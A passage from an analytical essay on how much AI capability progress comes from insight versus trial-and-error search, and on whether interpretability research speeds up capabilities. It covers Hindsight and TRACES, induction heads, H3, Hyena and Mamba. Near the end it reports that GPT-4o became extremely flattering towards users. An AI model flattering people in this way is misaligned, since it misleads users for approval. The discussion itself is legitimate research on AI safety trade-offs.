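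Part of the gap between Hindsight and TRACES comes from the periods they covered. Hindsight considered only work done after the Second World War, whereas TRACES went back much further. In TRACES, 70% of the non-mission events had happened at least 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones. If we discard everything older than 20 years, and assume that all events other than the non-mission ones followed the mission-oriented timetable, the non-mission share falls from 70% to about 53%. It falls to 48% if we keep only the last ten years. A shorter period therefore accounts for about 20 points of the gap and leaves nearly 50 unexplained.

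Differences in definitions and samples must account for most of the rest, although nobody can separate their effects using the published totals. Hindsight counted basic research on an assigned problem as directed, so its 0.3% excludes a good deal of science. Some of its categories, such as developing a new material, could plausibly count as either mission or non-mission work under TRACES. Hindsight also studied weapons, while TRACES included civilian inventions such as the contraceptive pill and the video recorder.

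Weighting was a problem in Hindsight too, because it counted every event equally. Critics pointed out that one of its few events from basic science was the invention of the transistor. Weighting the events by their consequences might have led to a very different conclusion, as with the Transformer.

Sherwin and Isenson were more careful about the 0.3% figure than people who quote it usually are. They didn't question the value of undirected science over 50 years or more, but thought it mostly reached engineers in compressed form, through established theories, handbooks and university courses. A count of separate events would miss that contribution. A list of deep learning innovations would also miss what every researcher had learned about optimisation or linear algebra before the project began.

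More than half a century later, people still disagree about which study to believe. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, describes the Department of Defense's analysis as objective and the Foundation's studies as "very unscientific". Both organisations had an interest in the answer, since each study favoured the kind of research its sponsor paid for. A company that sells interpretability tools, or a safety group that wants to publish its results, would have a similar interest if it classified deep learning innovations.

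### What to report

A single percentage hides nearly all of these choices. A study of insight and search should report a range instead, with enough detail for readers to see what produces it:

1. Say what the share is a share of: the number of innovations, the logarithm of the efficiency gain, or the whole improvement in performance. Give the starting model, the period and the level of compute.
2. Calculate the share with at least three sets of weights: equal weights, gains measured at small scale, and gains extrapolated to large scale. Use combined gains where someone has measured them.
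3. For each set of weights, count mixed items first as insight and then as search. Report *measurement* and *undetermined* items separately, and print the lowest and highest results.
4. Name every deciding item, meaning any innovation whose label can move the share by ten points or more. Set out the evidence for its label next to the result.
5. Publish the coders' original table of agreements, kappa, and the total weight of the items they disagreed about. Say who paid for the work.
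6. When comparing the result with another study, change the sample, the definitions and the period one at a time. Then repeat the changes in a different order, because the order can alter how much each one seems to matter.

For the gains that Gundlach and colleagues estimate between the LSTM and 2023, the entry would give the insight-driven share of the logarithmic efficiency gain as 0% to 84%, with a further 16% from measurement. It would list the Transformer as the deciding item, at 72 points, and mixture-of-experts as the next largest, at about 9 points and not yet coded.

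## Using the share to judge interpretability spillover

An interpretability researcher deciding whether to publish wants to know how much her result would speed up capabilities. She couldn't learn this even from a perfectly classified list of past innovations. Suppose 60% of past gains were insight-driven. Most of those insights might have come from algebra, knowledge of chips or experience with earlier models, and only 2% from looking inside a trained network. She couldn't predict from either percentage what would happen if interpretability researchers doubled their output next year.

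| Quantity | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Past share of understanding | How much of the gain began with any good reason? | The coded list |
| Past share of interpretability | How much depended on examining trained networks? | The kind of reason that coders note beside each item |
| Marginal effect | How much faster would gains come with more interpretability now? | Similar searches with and without it |

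Interpretability's past share could be close to zero simply because the field had little to offer until recently. The share could also be large but the marginal effect small, if researchers have already used the easy results. Even if 50 published findings had led to no capability gains, the true chance of a gain per finding could still be as high as 6% (the 95% upper confidence limit). *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* argues that a few findings have most of the impact, so five harmless publications are little reassurance about a sixth, more important one.

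Someone responding to Hubinger's account of Olah's views distinguished knowing how a particular trained model computes its answers from knowing why a certain architecture or training setting works well. They argued that the first mostly helps safety and the second mostly helps capabilities. Olah accepted the distinction but pointed out that many people expect knowledge of trained models to lead to better designs. A researcher learns little more from an ordinary experiment than whether the loss went up or down, but she could learn much more by looking inside the model.

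Olah's example was InceptionV1, an image classifier in which the neurons that detect curved surfaces all form in one place. A designer who wanted the model to recognize shapes better might add neurons there. But Olah admitted that while his team was thinking about this, somebody else added layers more or less at random, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results.

### From induction heads to Mamba

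The best-known case of a finding about trained models leading to new designs involves *in-context learning*, a language model's ability to pick up patterns from the text it is given. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied a mechanism called an *induction head* in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, an induction head makes "Potter" more likely to come next.

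In small Transformers, two attention heads in different layers do this together. The earlier head copies information about each word into the word after it, so "Potter" carries information about "Harry". When "Harry" appears again, the later head finds the word with that information and copies it. This also works for pairs of words that never occurred together in training.

Olsson and colleagues examined 34 Transformers at many points in training and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. In-context learning appeared abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and induction heads formed at the same time. They suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of any size. They rated the evidence as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but medium and correlational in large models.

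Later that year, another team used this work to study *state space models*, which read text one step at a time and keep a memory of fixed size. If $u_i$ is the input at step $i$ and $x_i$ is the memory, the model calculates

$$x_i = Ax_{i-1} + Bu_i, \qquad y_i = Cx_i + Du_i,$$

where $y_i$ is the output and training sets the other values. A state space model's cost grows almost in proportion to the text's length, rather than with its square as in attention, but these models were worse at predicting text.

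To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) gave small networks two toy tasks in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*. In the induction task, the network had to recall which symbol had followed a special marker earlier. In associative recall, it read pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3", then saw "a" again and had to answer "2". Existing state space models did badly, so Fu and colleagues designed a layer called H3 to do both tasks. They then trained larger networks on web text and measured perplexity, where lower is better.

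| | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

H3 combines a short memory of recent symbols, a long memory and two multiplications. When the network reads "2", the short memory still holds "a". The first multiplication stores "2" in the long memory only if "a" came just before it, and the second outputs "2" when "a" appears again. This is close to how an induction head works, since one part tracks the preceding symbol and another finds the match.

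The toy tasks were useful but imperfect guides. S4D beat Gated State Spaces on both but still did worse on real text. H3's lead over Gated State Spaces also shrank from 3.0 points to 0.2 (19.6 against 19.8) when Fu and colleagues kept two ordinary attention layers in the network. A plausible explanation is that the attention layers already supplied most of the recall that H3 was designed to provide.

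*Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of state space models, credits the H3 paper with concretely diagnosing the gap with attention and closing most of it. Interpretability contributed to the diagnosis, because Fu and colleagues cite the claim that the abilities state space models lacked underlie in-context learning. But they trace associative recall to a 2016 paper, six years older than the work on induction heads. They took H3's multiplications from linear attention and the starting values of its long memory from earlier state space research.

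In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) went further with toy tasks, which they describe as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", the branch that tries to reverse-engineer a network's computations. They made the tasks harder with longer sequences and larger vocabularies, and used them to compare six ways of building the filters in a new layer called Hyena. In coding terms, they had a reason for trying this kind of design and used trials to select the version.

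With 355 million parameters, Hyena roughly matched a Transformer while using $3.93 \times 10^{19}$ operations instead of $4.77 \times 10^{19}$, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.2. A smaller pair of models used almost equal compute. Poli and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the designs ranked the same on the toy tasks as on real text at a fixed sequence length. This suggests that researchers could reject some bad designs without full training runs.

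Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, identified a different weakness. In earlier state space models, the values that control the memory stay the same whatever the model reads, so it can't choose which words to store. Mamba calculates some of these values from the current word. In the simplest case, this gives

$$h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t x_t,$$

where $h_t$ is the memory, $x_t$ is the current input and $g_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. The model ignores the word if $g_t$ is near 0 and replaces its memory with the word if $g_t$ is near 1.

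Gu and Dao used the induction task as one of their two motivating examples. The other, *selective copying*, requires a model to remember certain symbols while ignoring irrelevant ones between them. Adding a mechanism for selecting what to store raised a basic state space model's accuracy on this task from 18.3% to 97.0%. H3, which Fu and colleagues had designed for recall, reached only 57.0%.

A small Mamba network trained on induction sequences of 256 symbols could still solve the task on sequences of about a million, but it had to recall only one symbol from a vocabulary of 16. Mamba's memory has a fixed size, so it must eventually fill up if the model has to reproduce a long passage. On ordinary language tests, a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba averaged 63.3%, against 59.1% for Pythia, a Transformer of the same size trained on the same data.

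Much of Mamba's design had nothing to do with interpretability. Gu and Dao point out that the formula above is the gating used in older recurrent networks, and that a 2020 paper they wrote with colleagues had already let one of the values vary over time. The main obstacle was speed, because a fast training method that works with fixed values doesn't work with varying ones. Gu and Dao solved this by using an existing parallel algorithm and doing the calculation in the chip's small, fast memory.

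| | From interpretability | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| H3 | The induction task, and the argument that recall matters | Associative recall, linear attention, earlier state space models |
| Hyena | Toy tasks for comparing designs | H3, long filters, fast algorithms for structured matrices |
| Mamba | The induction task, as one of two examples | Selective copying, recurrent gates, H3's layout, parallel computation |

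Two widely available model families from 2025, IBM's Granite 4.0 and NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 2, include models that replace most attention layers with layers from Mamba-2, Mamba's successor. These models keep a few attention layers, as Fu and colleagues did. The main benefit is that processing long texts takes fewer computing resources. The companies behind the leading closed models don't publish enough about their designs for outsiders to tell whether they use anything similar.

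Barnett's catalogue is based on Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which are Transformers without state space layers. A count based on these models would include nothing from this line of research, even though other developers have adopted its results.

### How much credit interpretability deserves

Magdalena Wache treated H3 as a real example of a danger that people in AI safety had mostly discussed in theory. There is good evidence that work on induction heads at least influenced H3's design. Hobbhahn and Chan report in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* that researchers behind two capability papers, apparently H3 and Hyena, confirmed that this work was a core motivation.

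Lawrence Chan didn't think H3 should change anyone's mind much, because researchers had credited interpretability with improvements before and, as far as he knew, none had held up in larger models. Mamba made him less confident, and he called this line of work the strongest argument that interpretability has concrete capability spillovers. He said his earlier reassurance that such advances were extremely unlikely to improve frontier models now seemed substantially weaker.

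He still doubted that interpretability deserved much Shapley credit for Mamba. People had studied how networks perform toy tasks long before anyone described induction heads, and Gu and Dao didn't use the main measurements from Olsson and colleagues' paper. He wasn't very sure of this, and another objection is that "inspired by" isn't a quantity. State space models might have reached the same point without interpretability. But being unable to measure the inspiration doesn't justify setting the credit at zero any more than it justifies setting it at half.

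Chan's reasons fit a claim about what would be lost without a line of research better than they fit a claim about its Shapley value. Suppose, as an invented example, that the older recall task and the work on induction heads would each, alone and independently, have given researchers an 80% chance of finding something like H3. Researchers with both would have a 96% chance. Each source gets a Shapley share of 50%, because they are equally useful and either could have come first. But removing the work on induction heads would lower the chance only from 96% to 80%, a loss of one sixth.

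The loss is more relevant to publishing, because interpretability researchers could not withdraw the 2016 paper, which was already public. On these numbers, interpretability deserved half the credit for H3, but H3 would probably have appeared without it.

Dated records could narrow the disagreement considerably. If Fu and colleagues were already testing state space models on associative recall before Olsson and colleagues published their paper in March 2022, interpretability probably contributed little beyond confidence and a citation. If they chose the task after reading about induction heads, interpretability probably brought the discovery forward. Even then, bringing it forward by three months would matter much less than bringing it forward by three years, and a credit share doesn't distinguish between the two.

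### What counts as interpretability

Potts lists several other cases in his reply to sceptics. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a method for seeing which parts of an image a network responded to and used it to find a record-setting image classifier. Potts also says that induction heads led to H3 and a later model, BASED, and that researchers found better ways of steering language models by studying the models' internal causes and effects.

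Another of his examples is the study of *attention sinks*, which are tokens, often the first in a text, that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. In ordinary attention, the weights must add up to one, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. If a developer saves memory by discarding the oldest part of a long text, including the sink, the model's predictions can suddenly become much worse. Keeping the first few tokens largely prevents this.

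*Register tokens* address a related problem in image models. Some of these models store general information about the image in unimportant patches, such as an area of sky, which distorts how they represent those patches. Developers can add a few blank tokens to hold this information instead.

Attention sinks and register tokens look like better evidence of spillover than H3 does. In both cases, someone examined a trained network, found something odd and made a change that addressed it directly. H3's designers took a task and an argument from interpretability, then built a different kind of network. But none of these examples has a measured compute-equivalent gain comparable with the one for the Transformer. The attention-sink work also makes a trained model cheaper to run by letting it discard old text safely, and a count of training gains would leave that out.

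The list changes a great deal with the definition of interpretability:

| Definition | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Reverse-engineering the circuits in a trained network | Induction heads, and at most part of the credit for H3, Hyena and Mamba |
| Any examination of a trained network's internal values | The above, plus Zeiler and Fergus's classifier, attention sinks and register tokens |
| Any analysis of how networks learn and behave | The above, plus better positional encodings, batch normalization and the rescaling trick |

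Potts uses something like the broadest definition when he credits interpretability with all major innovations. Under that definition, most of the insight-driven share belongs to interpretability, except for methods based on reasoning about chips, such as FlashAttention. Under the narrowest definition, interpretability's share of the same innovations could be close to zero.

Either definition is acceptable, but it should match the decision it's used for. A safety group that reverse-engineers circuits shouldn't count the history of positional encodings as evidence that its own papers are dangerous, and a company selling interpretability tools shouldn't use that history to show that its tools will improve a customer's model. Coders can avoid the problem by recording what the researchers examined, such as the loss curve, the size of the numbers in each layer or a particular circuit.

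### What a small improvement is worth

Suppose that interpretability gives a team slightly better ideas and raises its hit rate from 5% to 6%. Using the formula for repeated independent trials, this is the effect on teams with different budgets:

| | 5% hit rate | 6% hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one hit in 20 trials | 64% | 71% |
| Chance of at least one hit in 200 trials | 99.996% | 99.9996% |
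| Average number of trials to the first hit | 20 | 16.7 |
| Expected hits in 200 trials | 10 | 12 |

The better ideas add seven percentage points to the chance of success for a team that can run only 20 trials, but almost nothing for a team running 200, which was practically certain to succeed anyway. Someone who looked only at the chance of success would conclude that interpretability can't help a large company.

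That conclusion would be wrong, because a large company doesn't stop after one hit. It gets 12 hits instead of 10, as many as a 20% bigger testing budget would give it. Each hit takes 3.3 fewer trials on average, which saves about \$170 if a trial costs \$50 and about \$330,000 if it costs \$100,000.

An effect of this size would also be very hard to detect. A researcher would need about 8,100 trials in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between hit rates of 5% and 6% at the usual 5% significance level. ASI-Arch ran 1,773 in its main search, and Karpathy's agent ran 700. Interpretability could be giving an AI company a fifth more gains without anyone being able to show it from the logs.

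Interpretability might help more by supplying tests that need little compute than by supplying ideas. Suppose a toy task passes 90% of useful designs and 20% of useless ones. If 5% of designs are useful, then 4.5% of all designs are useful and pass, while 19% are useless and pass. The hit rate among designs that pass is $4.5/23.5$, or 19%, so a team needs about five full training runs for each hit instead of 20.

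These error rates are hypothetical, and Fu and colleagues' results show that a toy task can rank two designs in the wrong order. The team still has to think of the designs and run the toy task on all of them. But this calculation shows how a finding could matter without being the central idea behind any innovation. A coder who asked only where each winning idea came from would miss the contribution, because the toy task helped by eliminating weaker designs.

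### When experiments become cheap

AI agents that run their own experiments might seem to make understanding less valuable. If a program can try hundreds of changes over a weekend, a company has less reason to pay somebody to work out which ones are promising. Insight's share of the credit does fall as the number of trials rises, but the number of extra gains from better ideas can rise at the same time. Here is what a team with \$100,000 to spend would expect:

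| Cost per trial | Trials | Hits at 5% | Hits at 6% | Extra hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$1,000 | 100 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| \$100 | 1,000 | 50 | 60 | 10 |

The improvement is 20% in both cases, but it produces ten times as many extra hits when trials require few resources. This assumes the team never runs out of useful changes to find. If only 40 existed, a search with 1,000 trials would find most of them at either hit rate, and the better ideas would mainly help the team find them sooner.

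Real searches probably fall between these cases. A search like Karpathy's, which partly corrected mistakes in one particular program, could run out of easy improvements quite quickly. The space of new architectures is much larger, and a good reason to look in one part of it might remain valuable no matter how easy trials become to run.

The cost of testing at full scale may also change the result. Agents can run small experiments cheaply, but a company still has to test whether a change works in a large model. If small trials produce hundreds of apparent winners, the expensive step is choosing which to test further. An interpretability tool would be most useful at that point if it could show why a change helped a small model and whether the same reason applied to a large one. Nobody seems to have shown that current tools can do this reliably.

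Automation could increase spillover in another way. A human team might overlook an interpretability paper or take months to try its ideas, whereas a system like ASI-Arch, which draws on a library of papers, could test them within days of publication. Papers could then have a larger effect without containing better ideas, so spillover from the years when only people read them may be a poor guide to future spillover.

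### Whether safety benefits come first

Olah's main reply to worries about spillover was that trial and error and neural architecture search are hard to beat. He thought designing models from an understanding of their insides would need a lot more progress to compete with them. Interpretability can help with safety without outperforming these methods, because it only has to reveal something a developer needs to know. He therefore expected significant safety benefits before any acceleration of capabilities, and thought he had already seen some of these benefits. He said he would be more cautious if interpretability already seemed to be speeding up capabilities.

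The weak point in this argument is that interpretability can help capabilities without beating trial and error. In the example with hit rates of 5% and 6%, the team still works by trial and error, but more of its attempts succeed. Poli and colleagues used toy tasks partly inspired by interpretability to compare candidates, then trained the resulting design in the normal way. The threshold at which interpretability starts to affect capabilities may be much lower than Olah's comparison suggests.

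Olah also explained why the two kinds of benefit might arrive together. He had asked respected researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability, and nearly all wanted practical steps for improving their models. More researchers would presumably work on interpretability once it offered such steps, but it would then also start to help capabilities.

Evidence from the past few years only partly supports his prediction. Trial and error remains a strong competitor, as ASI-Arch and Karpathy's agent show, while Goodfire's alternative is still limited to relatively simple behaviours. Mamba is a partial exception, because Gu and Dao first diagnosed what earlier models couldn't do and then produced a serious rival to the Transformer, at least at the sizes they tested. But they did so mostly by reasoning about state space models, so Mamba is weak evidence for designs based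 on the insides of trained networks.

Olah's prediction that safety would benefit before capabilities looks more doubtful. In August 2025, Potts wrote that interpretability hadn't come close to making AI safer, although he was optimistic about the long run. His example was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely flattering towards its users. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as is publicly known, nobody found a circuit that caused it. Potts could name several capability improvements that came from interpretability but no comparable success in safety.

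However, Potts seems to apply different standards to the two lists. He counts "free-form analysis" as interpretability when he discusses capabilities, but not when he says people used it to trace the causes of GPT-4o's flattery. Counting it in both lists would make the GPT-4o diagnosis a safety success. Excluding it from both would remove the basis for his claim about all major innovations and leave a few capability examples, such as H3, where interpretability's contribution is hard to measure.

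Alternatively, the two benefits may arrive together. One researcher quoted in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* argues that people's ability to align a network and their ability to improve it both grow roughly in proportion to how well they understand it. If so, a breakthrough would help both, and Olah's argument would be less reassuring about the most important results, because a tool good enough to show whether a model is deceiving its developers might also show them how to make it more capable.
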